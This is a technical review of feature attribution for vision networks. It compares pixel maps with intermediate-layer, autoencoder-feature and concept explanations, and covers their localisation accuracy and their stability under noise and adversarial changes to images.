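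They also estimated how strongly each feature affected features in the next layer and, through them, the logit. For one photograph of a freight car, the features that led to the label represented graffiti, a container and a wheel. Graffiti is common on freight cars but doesn't make something a freight car. In seven classes with a misleading cue of this kind, they switched off the feature for the cue. The area under the ROC curve, which measured how well the network separated real examples from pictures with only the cue, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while the network's overall accuracy barely changed. A pixel map might have highlighted the graffiti, but it wouldn't have identified a feature to switch off.

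Features don't come with names, so people usually name one by looking at the images that activate it most. But *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) points out that a texture feature and a colour feature often respond to the same patches. The paper therefore changes the activations along a feature's direction and reconstructs the image to show what the feature adds. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives the image encoder a blank white image, pushes the encoder's activations along the feature's direction, and has an attached language model describe what the picture shows.

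### Contributions of hidden units

A strongly active unit may not support the label. In the example above, the wheel channel has the largest activation, 4, but counts against "labrador retriever". *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyses contributions instead of activations. It applies integrated gradients to the hidden units of ResNet-50 for 50,000 images and adds up the scores within each channel, much as in channel attribution. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on the results to find sets of channels that contribute together, which it calls modes.

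To check the modes, they removed channels and measured what the network could still classify. Removing 2 per cent of the channels, chosen from the two modes most closely linked to "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that spider but left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only those channels had the opposite effect. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, choosing channels by contribution gave more precise control than choosing them by activation. The method also worked on a vision transformer, though removing channels was less effective there.

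### From a layer back to the pixels

A layer's features still leave open which pixels made them active. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, attach a pixel map to the vector of activations at each position. In a convolutional network, they split each vector $v$ into the parts that came from positions in the layer below. If $\hat{v}_i$ is the part from position $i$, that position's share is

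$$\mu_i = \frac{\hat{v}_i \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

Suppose $v = (3, 4)$ is the sum of the parts $(3, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$. Their shares are 13/25 = 0.52 and 12/25 = 0.48, which add up to 1. The pixel map for $v$ is then 0.52 times the first position's map plus 0.48 times the second's. Repeating this layer by layer reaches the pixels without computing a gradient in the lower part of the network.

This kind of tracing matters even more for vision transformers, because they mix information from distant patches early on. In one transformer, a feature the paper labels "Despair" was most active on an irrelevant patch of background, while its pixel map highlighted spilled pills. Another feature was active in places that seemed arbitrary, but the pixel maps showed that its images shared the number three, as three round objects, a group of three figures or the digit 3. Kim, Han and Kwak trace features in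 these networks with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, so the pixel maps again depend on a backward pass.

### The case against redundant pixels

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A-FMI*, argue that redundancy makes pixel maps both fragile and similar to edge maps. Neighbouring pixels usually have nearly the same value, so the network's output on ordinary photographs does little to determine how credit should be divided between them. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value $x$, weights of 1 and 1 give an output of $2x$, and so do weights of 51 and −49. If a network behaves like the first model near one image and like the second near another, its predictions follow the same rule but its gradient maps look completely different. Zhang and colleagues propose scoring the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead, because those maps are only weakly correlated.

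Weakly correlated doesn't mean independent, though. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which differ slightly in how droopy or long the ear is. If two of them are nearly always active together, the credit is as hard to divide between them as between neighbouring pixels. Reducing redundancy may help, but it can't be the whole case for intermediate layers. A fuller argument has four premises:

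1. Deeper features change little when the image changes in small, meaningless ways.
2. A gradient that stops at a late layer passes through fewer nonlinear and pooling steps than one that continues to the pixels.
3. A coarse map cannot hold fine grain.
4. The units of the explanation mean something to people.

The proposed conclusion is that explanations built from intermediate features are less prone to the problems of pixel maps. These problems are separate and have to be assessed separately. The stability of the features and gradients affects fragility, the coarseness of the map affects speckle, and the meaning of the units affects what a person can learn from the explanation. Showing that late-layer maps are smooth therefore doesn't establish that they are stable.

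### How much deep features move

Training rewards a network for giving the same label to very different pictures of the same thing, so its later features have to ignore much of what differs between those pictures. The animal-forehead feature is an example. Kim, Kim and colleagues also compared the features that led to the label in pairs of images. The overlap grew in the later layers when both images belonged to the same class, and stayed low when they didn't.

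That evidence concerns ordinary photographs. One early feature in the same transformer was very sensitive to position. It responded to L-shaped corners that lined up with the grid of patches into which the network divides the image, but not to the same corners when they fell across several patches. Later layers might compensate for this, but having features clearly doesn't guarantee tolerance to small changes.

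Deliberate changes are a more serious problem. Imperceptible changes can make a network mislabel an image, and the upper part of the network sees the image only through the layer's activations. If the label changes, the activations must have changed too. When only linear steps follow the layer, we can say by how much. A change $\Delta S$ in the logit requires

$$\|\Delta A\| \;\ge\; \frac{|\Delta S|}{\|w\|}$$

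where $w$ contains the derivatives of the logit with respect to the activations. Olah and colleagues accept the point: the features that make up a model can be fooled just as the model can. They reply that a detector doesn't need to be flawless to be useful.

An attack on the explanation keeps the output nearly constant, but this does not limit where Grad-CAM's highlight can be. ResNet-50 averages each of its last feature maps over all positions and passes the averages to one linear layer. If the activations that signal a truck moved from the cells over the truck to the cells over the cloud, every average and every logit would stay the same, but the highlight would move to the cloud.

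We can't tell from the algebra whether an imperceptible change to the image can move the activations in this way. Each late activation depends on many pixels, which gives an attacker many values to adjust, but neighbouring activations share most of those pixels, so changing one activation will usually change those around it. Only experiments can settle this, and not all the results favour intermediate layers. Under random noise, Kim, Han and Kwak measured lower stability for Grad-CAM than for the plain gradient.

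### What the shorter gradient leaves out

The chain rule shows what stopping at a layer saves. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixels, the pixel gradient is

$$\nabla_x S_c = J(x)^\top\, \nabla_A u_c$$

A small change to the image can alter the pixel gradient by changing $J$ or the upper part's gradient $\nabla_A u_c$, or both. A layer's gradient depends only on $\nabla_A u_c$. In VGG-16, the pixel gradient passes back through 15 ReLU layers and five max-pooling steps, while Grad-CAM's gradient passes back through only two ReLU layers and one max-pooling step.

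The advantage is even greater in ResNet-50, because only averaging and a linear layer follow the last feature maps. The derivatives of a class score with respect to those maps are therefore the same for every image, and no attack on the image can change them. Grad-CAM's weights for a class are also constant, so its map varies only with the activations. Olah and colleagues similarly consider attribution between adjacent layers well founded because the step between them is essentially linear. In their experience, attribution to high-level features is also much more consistent than attribution to the input, but they give no measurements.

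Averaging also removes some grain. A strided layer can leave a gradient that alternates between 2 and 1. Grad-CAM replaces these values with their average, 1.5, so the alternating pattern doesn't appear in the map.

The benefit is smaller in the middle of a network, where the gradient still has to pass through many layers. For their heatmaps of GoogLeNet's hidden layers, Olah and colleagues had to remove checkerboard patterns and change how the gradient passes through max-pooling. They divided the gradient among the activations in each window in proportion to their size, rather than giving it all to the largest. Melander and colleagues found that activation times gradient was noisy for single images, so they used integrated gradients with ten steps. Kim, Kim and colleagues corrected the gradients between the layers of a vision transformer. This raised the faithfulness of the features they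 selected from 74 to 94 per cent, where faithfulness measures how much of the network's output those features can reproduce by themselves.

A layer's gradient can be zero for a unit that affected the output, just as a pixel's gradient can, and Zhang and colleagues show that this problem affects Grad-CAM. Their method, much like DeepLIFT, compares the activations with those for a reference image, here a black one, and uses the average slope between the two.

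But to get a steadier gradient, we give up explaining the lower part of the network. In the extreme case, we could attribute the logit to itself. The derivative would be 1 for every image, which is perfectly stable but uninformative. At the last convolutional layer, an explanation of a labrador label can show that ear activation in the top left supported the label, but not why the ear channel was active there. If an attack made that channel respond to a cloud, the explanation would correctly show ear evidence at the cloud, but it wouldn't show the error in the earlier layers that put it there.

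Tracing an intermediate-layer explanation back to the pixels can reintroduce the problems of pixel-level attribution. To show which parts of an image activate a mode, Melander and colleagues let the gradient pass only through the mode's channels and multiply the result by the pixel values. This is input times gradient applied to part of the network, and it has the same drawbacks. Kim, Han and Kwak compute their shares in convolutional networks without this multiplication, but their rule is still only one possible way to divide credit, and nothing in the network's output shows that it is the right one.

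### What a coarse grid can and cannot show

A 7 by 7 map can represent at most 3.5 cycles per image in each direction. The 14 by 14 map that Grad-CAM computes for VGG-16 can represent at most 7, compared with 112 for a map of 224 by 224 pixels. Apart from small effects of enlarging the map, a Grad-CAM heatmap therefore can't contain the fine grain of a pixel gradient.

This limit comes from the grid on which we draw the explanation. Averaging a pixel gradient map over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels also gives a 7 by 7 map with the same limit of 3.5 cycles, so we don't need an intermediate layer just to make the map coarse. The highlight can still move on a coarse grid, for example from a truck to the cloud above it, since the two can easily fall in different cells. A 7 by 7 map can even be speckled, with bright and dark cells alternating across the image.

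The grid also affects how stable a map appears to be. One cell of a 7 by 7 map covers 1,024 pixels of the enlarged image, so the top 1,000 pixels lie roughly within the brightest cell. While that cell stays the brightest, the top-1000 overlap is high, even if every other cell changes. If another cell becomes slightly brighter, the overlap can fall sharply although the two maps look almost the same. For a fair comparison between pixels and a layer, both maps must be drawn on the same grid, and preferably both gradients should stop at the same depth.

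Coarse maps lose information that people may need. Selvaraju and colleagues observed that Grad-CAM can locate a cat but can't show why the network called it a "tiger cat". Their Guided Grad-CAM uses guided backpropagation to add details such as stripes and pointed ears. But guided backpropagation can produce these details even for a network with random weights, so stripes in the map are weak evidence that the network used them.

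Enlarging the map also makes its positions look more precise than they are. A cell marks where a feature was active, which may not be where the evidence was, as the "Despair" feature and the spilled pills show. The two are usually closer in a convolutional network, because each layer combines information only from nearby positions.

### Whether the units have clear meanings

People struggle to read pixel maps. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture. In some training sets the word always named the class, and in others it was often wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without words to measure how much each relied on the word. When they showed 50 people maps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad and asked how important the picture and the word had been, people identified the more important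 one only 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

The TCAV scores closely followed what the networks had relied on. But the comparison is uneven because no participant had to interpret a TCAV score. The researchers had also supplied the two concepts to compare. With a real classifier, people may not think to test the concept it relies on.

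*Local vs distributed representations* (2024) tested whether features found without such guidance are easier to understand than single neurons. The study used ResNet50 and recruited 560 participants, of whom 393 passed the checks. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then picked which of two new images belonged with the first nine. The unit was either a single neuron or a direction found by non-negative matrix factorisation. People did better with the directions, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. Switching off a direction also lowered the logit more than switching off a neuron, except in one group of layers.

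The study describes its test as only a loose proxy for interpretability. A participant can see that nine pictures belong together without understanding what the network responds to in them. If all nine show fish, for example, the participant can choose the new fish without noticing that the unit responds to scales. To prevent this, the two sets of images in a second experiment were more alike in subject, but this only partly worked.

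Kim, Kim and colleagues rated how clear features and neurons were without knowing which were which, and so did 16 non-experts. Both groups found the features clearer in every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and included features for things like vanishing points or the space between two objects. This limits the choice of layer, because the middle layers offer a compromise between explaining more of the network and shortening the gradient.

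Units that respond to several unrelated things weaken the explanation. Olah and colleagues found neurons in GoogLeNet that respond to both cats and cars. If such a neuron has a high channel attribution for a photograph, the score can be correct, but we may still not know what the network detected.

Sparse autoencoders reduce this problem but have others. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) list three in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. One concept can split across several features, as when "striped belly" becomes one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A general feature can have gaps where more specialised ones take over. Concepts that often occur together can also merge into one feature.

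To measure how well features match human concepts, Klotz and colleagues first looked for small sets of features that were active on the same images that people had given a certain label, such as a striped belly. They then made pairs of synthetic images that differed in just one such attribute and checked whether the matching features switched on or off with it. Autoencoders with more features matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the changes in the image pairs. Having more features makes coincidental matches more likely, so a feature can be active on the labelled images without representing the attribute. Several existing measures of interpretability didn't reliably distinguish a trained autoencoder from an untrained one, much as some attribution methods give similar maps for trained and random networks.

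In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested how well a feature's activity can be predicted from a written description of the feature. A language model writes the description after reading captions of image patches and how active the feature was on each patch. A language model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other patches. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Standard measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder copies the activations or how few features are active at once, correlated neither with this score nor with one another. Chiaburu and colleagues call the evidence on these features' interpretability inconclusive.

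Even a feature with a clear meaning could be unstable, because the meaning doesn't limit how much an attack can change the feature's activity. Clear meanings would still make some failures easier to notice. If an attack changes the explanation for a labrador image from "floppy ear" to "wheel", a person can see that something is wrong, whereas speckled pixel maps are hard to tell apart. But if the supposed ear feature also responds to wheels, the explanation may read "floppy ear" both before and after the attack.

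## Pixel and layer attributions compared at the same depth

Grad-CAM usually differs from a pixel method such as integrated gradients in three ways: it uses a different formula, stops at a late layer, and draws its map on a coarse grid. If its map is better, any of these differences could be the reason. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, separated them by applying every method at the same layers and by blurring pixel maps until they were as smooth as layer maps.

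### Photographs in a grid

Their tests use pictures made of four photographs in a two-by-two grid, 448 pixels wide. The network had classified each photograph with a confidence of at least 0.99. In the first test, which they took from earlier work, the four photographs show different classes. A map for the class in the top left should put its positive scores there. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive part of the score at pixel $p$, the localisation score is

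$$L = \frac{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{target photograph}} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{grid}} A^+(p)}$$

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25.

A low score does not prove that the map is wrong, because the network takes the whole grid as input. In one grid with two breeds of dog, features of the second dog raised the logit for the first, so a faithful map should highlight both. Rao and colleagues built a stricter test called DiFull, in which the network processes each photograph separately and uses a separate copy of the classifying layers for each. The logit for the top-left photograph then cannot depend on the other three, so any attribution a map gives them is an error. They also put a second photograph of the same class in the bottom right, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class. A milder version, in which the convolutional layers can use pixels from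 across the borders, gave similar results.

Comparing methods at the same depth involves splitting the network at a chosen layer and treating everything below it as preprocessing, so that each method explains only the upper part. The tests were run at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer, with 2,000 maps per method in each test. All the maps were sorted by score and averaged within bands, from the best 2 per cent to the worst 2 per cent, instead of picking a few to show.

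### The same layer for every method

At the input, the gradient methods located the target photograph poorly, with positive scores almost as likely to fall outside it as inside. At the last convolutional layer, integrated gradients and input times gradient located it about as well as Grad-CAM.

For ResNet18, this agreement follows mostly from algebra. As in ResNet-50, the derivative of the logit is the same at every position in a channel of the last feature maps, so Grad-CAM's averaging over positions doesn't change it. Input times gradient and integrated gradients with a reference of zero therefore give the same map as Grad-CAM, apart from Grad-CAM's final ReLU. The result for VGG11, the other network, is more informative because max-pooling and several non-linear layers follow its last convolution.

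The plain gradient did not improve in the same way. On ResNet18 its map at the last layer is constant, so Rao and colleagues found the same chance-level score for every grid. On VGG11 the map was only slightly stronger in the correct photograph and had a checkerboard pattern from the max-pooling step. A late layer's gradient may be steady, but it contains little information about location. The other methods get that information from the activations they multiply the gradient by.

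Grad-CAM did badly at early layers. At the input it has only three weights, one for each colour channel, so it can only recolour the picture by taking a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values and setting negative results to zero. Rao and colleagues observed that Grad-CAM highlighted edges in all four photographs, whatever the class, and its median score was below that of a uniform map.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the tests to seven convolutional networks and every depth. Integrated gradients and input times gradient improved steadily from the input to the last layer, while Grad-CAM performed poorly except near the last layer.

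Only layer-wise relevance propagation located the target well at the input. The version they used passes back only positive contributions through the convolutional layers. When they gave positive contributions little or no extra weight, its pixel maps became poor too. They infer that the successful version carries the signs of the last layer's scores down to the pixels and neglects negative evidence. If so, its pixel map is largely a last-layer explanation in finer detail. They also show that this method can give high scores to pixels with no influence on the output if the network is rewritten in an equivalent form.

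### Credit for regions that cannot matter

The ranking changed in the DiFull test. Integrated gradients and input times gradient were almost perfect at every layer because the derivative with respect to a disconnected photograph is zero. Grad-CAM at the last layer also highlighted the bottom-right photograph, which showed the same class but had no effect on the logit.

For example, suppose the top-left and bottom-right photographs both show labradors, each photograph takes up one position in the feature map, and one channel responds to floppy ears. Suppose also that the logit depends only on the top-left position, with a weight of 0.4.

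| Photograph | Ear activation | Derivative | Input times gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Grad-CAM averages the four derivatives to 0.1 and applies that weight everywhere, so half of its score goes to a dog that has no effect on the classifier's output. Input times gradient uses the same layer but keeps the derivatives separate, so it avoids this mistake.

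The problem also occurs in a network trained with a blind spot. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, modified VGG16 so that its classifying layers ignored the bottom nine of the fourteen rows in the last feature maps, so nothing in the bottom 54 rows of pixels (24 per cent of the image) could affect the output. The network still classified 66.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent without the blind spot. They made 100 composite pictures with one animal in the visible part and another of the same species at the bottom.

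The error measure was the length of the bottom part of the map divided by the length of the whole map, with each treated as a vector of scores. A uniform map would score 49 per cent and a correct one zero. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 per cent. HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own derivative before adding up the channels, scored exactly zero. Grad-CAM's averaging therefore causes the error, not the choice of layer. Averaging does no harm in a network like ResNet-50, which treats all positions alike after the last convolution.

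HiResCAM's enlarged map was wrong in a different way. It was zero over the bottom 61 per cent of the image, although the network ignored only the bottom 24 per cent. The pixels in between could affect the output because activations higher up in the feature map depend on wide, overlapping regions of the image. HiResCAM correctly shows which activations the classifier used, but a viewer who reads its map as a map of pixels would wrongly rule out more than a third of the image.

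### Blurring a pixel map

If layer maps do better only because they are smooth, a blurred pixel map should do just as well. Rao and colleagues blurred the maps with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it. The standard deviation was a quarter of the kernel's width. On VGG11, integrated gradients at the input with a 257-pixel kernel located the target photograph better than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though integrated gradients explained the whole network.

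The blurred maps also tended to succeed and fail on the same grids as Grad-CAM. The table gives rank correlations, from the supplement by Rao and colleagues, between each method's localisation scores at the input and Grad-CAM's at the last layer.

| Network and method | No blur | 33 pixels | 65 pixels | 129 pixels | 257 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
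| ResNet18, integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| VGG11, input times gradient | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| ResNet18, input times gradient | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The highest correlation, 0.80, came with a 129-pixel kernel rather than the 257-pixel kernel that beat Grad-CAM. These correlations compare one localisation score per map, and two maps that highlight opposite corners of the target photograph can have the same score. A high correlation therefore does not mean that the maps look alike, although the examples that Rao and colleagues show do.

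Blurring helps partly because positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose the scores in the target photograph alternate between 5 and −3, and those in the other three alternate between 3 and −5. The average score is 1 in the target and −1 elsewhere, so the map contains the right answer. But the localisation score ignores negative values. It counts an average of 2.5 per pixel in the target and 1.5 in each of the others, which gives

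$$L = \frac{2.5}{2.5 + 3 \times 1.5} \approx 0.36$$

If we average neighbouring scores first, only the target stays positive and $L$ rises to 1. The test at the input counted the positive scores before the negative ones could offset them, so its poor results don't show that the gradients lacked information about location.

Rao and colleagues give a similar explanation. In a ReLU network, the products of input and gradient add up to the logit, apart from the contribution of the biases. If each part of the output depends on a fairly small region of the image, the sum of the products in that region is roughly its contribution.

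The biases may also explain why blurring failed for input times gradient on ResNet18. Unlike VGG11, that network uses batch normalisation, which subtracts an average from each activation. When Rao and colleagues tested a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, blurring brought no systematic improvement either. Suppose a layer subtracts an average of 3 from an activation $a$ and doubles the result, so its output is $2(a - 3)$. When $a$ is 2, the output is −2, which counts against the class, but input times gradient gives $2 \times 2 = 4$. The missing −6 is the bias, which the method leaves out and blurring cannot restore. Integrated gradients accounts for the change in output from a reference, so the constant cancels.

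On VGG11, blurring also outperformed SmoothGrad, which was applied to the same two methods with 15 noisy copies of each image and the best of several noise levels. Blurring needs no extra passes through the network. It slightly lowered results in the DiFull test because some of the attribution score spread across the borders between photographs.

The grid test favors heavy blurring, however, because it measures only which of four photographs matters. A 257-pixel kernel, with a standard deviation of about 64 pixels, reduces a pattern that repeats once per 224-pixel photograph to about a fifth of its strength, so little detail within a photograph survives. *FAME* (2026) shows the effect on a face recognition network, where the map for one face highlighted the nose, mouth and cheeks with moderate blurring but almost the entire face with heavy blurring.

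### What the layer still adds

Smoothing can therefore replace the move to a late layer for integrated gradients, at least for finding the right object, but not for input times gradient on ResNet18. That method located the target well at the last layer but poorly at the input, no matter how much Rao and colleagues blurred its map. ResNet18's last feature maps are followed only by averaging and a linear layer, with no more batch normalisation, which would explain why the method works better there.

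*Playing the network backward* also compares maps at matched coarseness. It uses the pointing game, which tests whether a map's highest score falls on the object. In a common version, a map passes if any of the pixels tied for the highest score is on the object. A pixel map usually has only one such pixel, but a map made of uniform blocks can have thousands, which gives it more chances to pass. Testing just one of the tied pixels, chosen at random, removed most of the advantage of two methods that score whole blocks of pixels.

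The paper then averaged every map over cells of 16 by 16 pixels. This narrowed the gaps between the leading methods, but Grad-CAM was still among the best on ResNet-50, so its advantage there cannot come only from a coarser grid. On ViT-B/16, two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation performed best.

These experiments show that a late layer's activations carry useful information about location, and that averaging pixel scores can recover much of it. They do not test fragility, because nobody altered the images between one map and the next, and none of them supports the general claim that intermediate layers are the remedy.

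### Which layer to explain

The choice of layer matters even with a fixed method. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off in which maps from near the input explain more of the network but locate objects poorly, while maps from near the output locate objects well but explain only the last few steps. However, the last layer is not always the best one for locating an object.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, computed gradient maps at the end of each of the four groups of layers in a ResNet-18. The maps became smoother with depth, and the high scores stayed on the object, a dog, until the last group, where they spread over a larger part of the image. This is weak evidence about ordinary attribution maps because it comes from a single illustration, and because these maps show which parts of a training image influenced a prediction on another image,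 whereas ordinary maps show which parts of an image raised its own logit.

In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) found that maps from layer 24 of their network did better than maps from layer 18 in a test that removes pixels and measures accuracy. This held for both the network's own feature maps and Grad-CAM. They designed the 24-layer network so that each channel keeps roughly the same meaning from layer to layer. For 100 ImageNet classes, the last layer has 600 channels, six per class, and the score for a class is the average of its six feature maps. Averaging those maps over channels but not positions therefore gives the Grad-CAM map without computing a gradient.

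That result may not carry over to other networks, because this design forces the last layer to consist of class maps. The paper also describes the test inconsistently. It says the most important pixels are removed first but treats high remaining accuracy as success, which makes sense only if the least important pixels are removed first.

The usual late-layer method failed on brain scans. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, used about 45,000 scans and trained three-dimensional ResNet-50 networks to predict quantities tied to a known region, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. They processed each quantity so that other regions carried no information about it. When they removed the known region from the scans, the networks explained almost none of the variation in the quantity, which confirmed that they relied on that region.

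On the brain scans, Grad-CAM's maps were often diffuse or in the wrong place, while SmoothGrad, a pixel method, consistently found the right regions. On ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM did well and SmoothGrad less well. Siegel and colleagues attribute this reversal to scans having subtler features and fewer sharply bounded objects than photographs. The size of the evidence probably matters too. A late layer's grid suits an object that fills half of a photograph, but a small brain structure may occupy only part of one cell.

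### Location and faithfulness

The brain experiment is stronger evidence of faithfulness than most localisation tests, because removing the region showed what the networks used. Tests on photographs usually take the labelled object as the target, but a network may rely on part of the object or on its surroundings. DiFull avoids this problem by checking whether a method assigns scores to regions that cannot affect the output. It does not evaluate scores inside the remaining region, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, so random scores confined to the target photograph would pass perfectly.

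How a test counts scores can also decide the result. Rao and colleagues found that RISE located the target photograph poorly at every layer, whereas in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* it was nearly perfect on similar grids. Suppose a map of a four-photograph grid gives 0.6 to every pixel in the target photograph and 0.5 to every other pixel. The target's share of the positive score is 0.6/(0.6 + 3 × 0.5), or 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected by chance. But the second paper counted only the pixels that stayed in the top 10 per cent on noisy copies of the grid, and in such a map those pixels would all be in the target photograph. RISE averages over random masks, so its maps may well have this form.

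A map can also score well on a deletion test while localising poorly. The certification paper removed the pixels that each map marked as important and recorded the network's confidence. At the last layer of ResNet-18, confidence dropped steeply even for the uninformative grid patterns from the plain gradient and guided backpropagation. The paper suggests that removing pixels in a grid disrupts the network regardless of where the evidence is.

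A map can also look more precise but be less faithful. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) applies two related methods, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, to a network that recognises hand signs. Grad-CAM++ produced compact highlights on the fingers, while Grad-CAM highlighted the whole hand and some of the background. Over 200 images, however, Grad-CAM scored better on both deletion (0.081 against 0.110, where lower is better) and insertion (0.888 against 0.774, where higher is better).

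When only the highlighted region remained visible, confidence fell by 97 per cent for Grad-CAM++ and by 54 per cent for Grad-CAM. That comparison favours whichever map covers more of the image. The deletion score is more convincing, because it tends to favour sharp maps and the broader map still scored better.

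## How layer-based and concept-based explanations respond to perturbed inputs

The simplest test of an explanation's robustness is to add random noise to the image. A harder test is to search for the small change that alters the explanation most, as Ghorbani and colleagues did with pixel maps.

### Random noise

Muzellec and colleagues computed maps for 1,280 ImageNet photographs with and without added random noise. Their stability score is the distance between the two maps, so a lower score means a more stable method. The table gives the scores for ResNet50, including maps made with FORGrad, their method for filtering high spatial frequencies out of the gradient.

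| Method | Unfiltered | With FORGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Plain gradient | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | – |
| RISE | 0.55 | – |
| Input times gradient | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | – |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| SquareGrad | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| VarGrad | 0.003 | 0.004 |

Grad-CAM's maps changed less than half as much as the plain gradient's, which fits the argument for intermediate layers, but the maps from four pixel methods changed even less. SmoothGrad has an advantage in this test because it already averages over noisy copies of the image, so a little more noise hardly changes the average. Guided backpropagation's steadiness may come partly from a defect, since its maps barely depend on which class they are supposed to explain.

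The scores also confirm that smooth maps aren't always steady. RISE and occlusion build their maps from large blocks, yet both scored worse than input times gradient. Filtering out fine detail made the plain gradient steadier but integrated gradients slightly less steady.

Kim, Han and Kwak also used random noise but found Grad-CAM less stable than the plain gradient, so the ranking may depend on the measure. The distance between two maps depends on the size of their scores as well as the pattern. If a gradient falls from 0.10 to 0.08, it changes by 0.02, or 20 per cent. Its square falls from 0.0100 to 0.0064, which is a smaller absolute change (0.0036) but a larger relative one (36 per cent). Squaring can therefore make a method look more than five times as steady unless the maps are first put on a common scale. This may partly explain the very low scores of SquareGrad and VarGrad.

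### Whether a very steady map is informative

SquareGrad averages the squared gradients over the noisy copies, while VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients, which is the average square minus the square of the average. In the three-pixel model $S = 3x_1 - x_2 + 2x_3 + 0.5$, the gradients are 3, −1 and 2 for every copy, so SquareGrad scores the pixels 9, 1 and 4, and VarGrad scores all three zero. VarGrad's map is stable but useless here, because the output depends on all three pixels.

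In a real network, VarGrad highlights pixels whose gradient fluctuates, and these pixels can still help locate the object. On ResNet50, VarGrad scored 0.36 for faithfulness (insertion minus deletion), compared with 0.31 for Grad-CAM, so its stability didn't come from ignoring the image. But neither VarGrad nor SquareGrad can show whether a pixel raises or lowers the logit, because both discard the sign.

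Muzellec and colleagues also rank the methods by adding faithfulness to μFidelity and subtracting the stability score. Without filtering, VarGrad comes first with 0.82 and SmoothGrad fourth with 0.46. About 60 per cent of that gap comes from the stability score, so the ranking depends heavily on a score that squaring may have reduced.

### Adversarial images and Grad-CAM

Random noise is a weak test of what an attacker could do. *ANROT-HELANet* (2025) shows Grad-CAM maps for adversarially altered images, using a network designed to learn new classes from a few examples and to withstand such changes. As the changes grew from 0.05 to 0.15, the network's accuracy fell, but the brightest region of the map stayed in roughly the same place for images of a sail, a fishing reel, a dome and a piano. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these changes are about 13 to 38 steps on the 255-step scale, larger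 than the 8 steps in the trailer-truck attack.

This is weak evidence that Grad-CAM is robust, because it consists of four pictures judged by eye and the network itself was built to be robust. The falling accuracy also means that some predictions changed. If the network now classifies the piano as something else, an unchanged map may not explain the new prediction.

Piland and colleagues note that earlier work used adversarial inputs to produce misleading maps of this kind. Altering a model's weights can also make Grad-CAM misleading.

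### Changing the pictures that define a concept

A TCAV score for a class such as "zebra" averages over many photographs, so altering a few of them has little effect. The concept's direction is easier to attack, because it depends on a small set of example pictures. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, altered 40 pictures of striped textures by at most 8 steps in each colour value. They left the network and the zebra photographs alone, so the predictions could not change. For each striped picture $x_i$, they searched for the change

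$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \big\|A(x_i + \delta) - \mu\big\|$$

where $A$ gives the layer's activations and $\mu$ is the average activation vector of 1,000 unrelated pictures. After the attack, the striped pictures still look striped to a person, but their activations are closer to those of ordinary pictures.

For example, suppose the concept's direction is the average activation of the striped pictures minus that of the random ones. With averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). If the gradient of the zebra logit at this layer is (0.5, 0.2), its dot product with the direction is 1.0, so stripes count in favour of "zebra". If the attack moves the striped average to (0.9, 1.1), the direction becomes (−0.1, 0.1) and the dot product becomes −0.03. Stripes now appear to count slightly against "zebra", although the gradient is the same. The average activations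 of the two sets now hardly differ, but the calculation still returns a direction.

Brown and Kvinge measured the effect in four GoogLeNet layers of increasing depth. Their score averages the derivative over the zebra photographs instead of counting how often it is positive. They also tested random noise added to the striped pictures and attacks designed for various layers.

| Layer | Unaltered | Random noise | Range over the attacks |
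|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| mixed3b | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.29 to 0.40 |
| mixed4a | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.19 to 0.35 |
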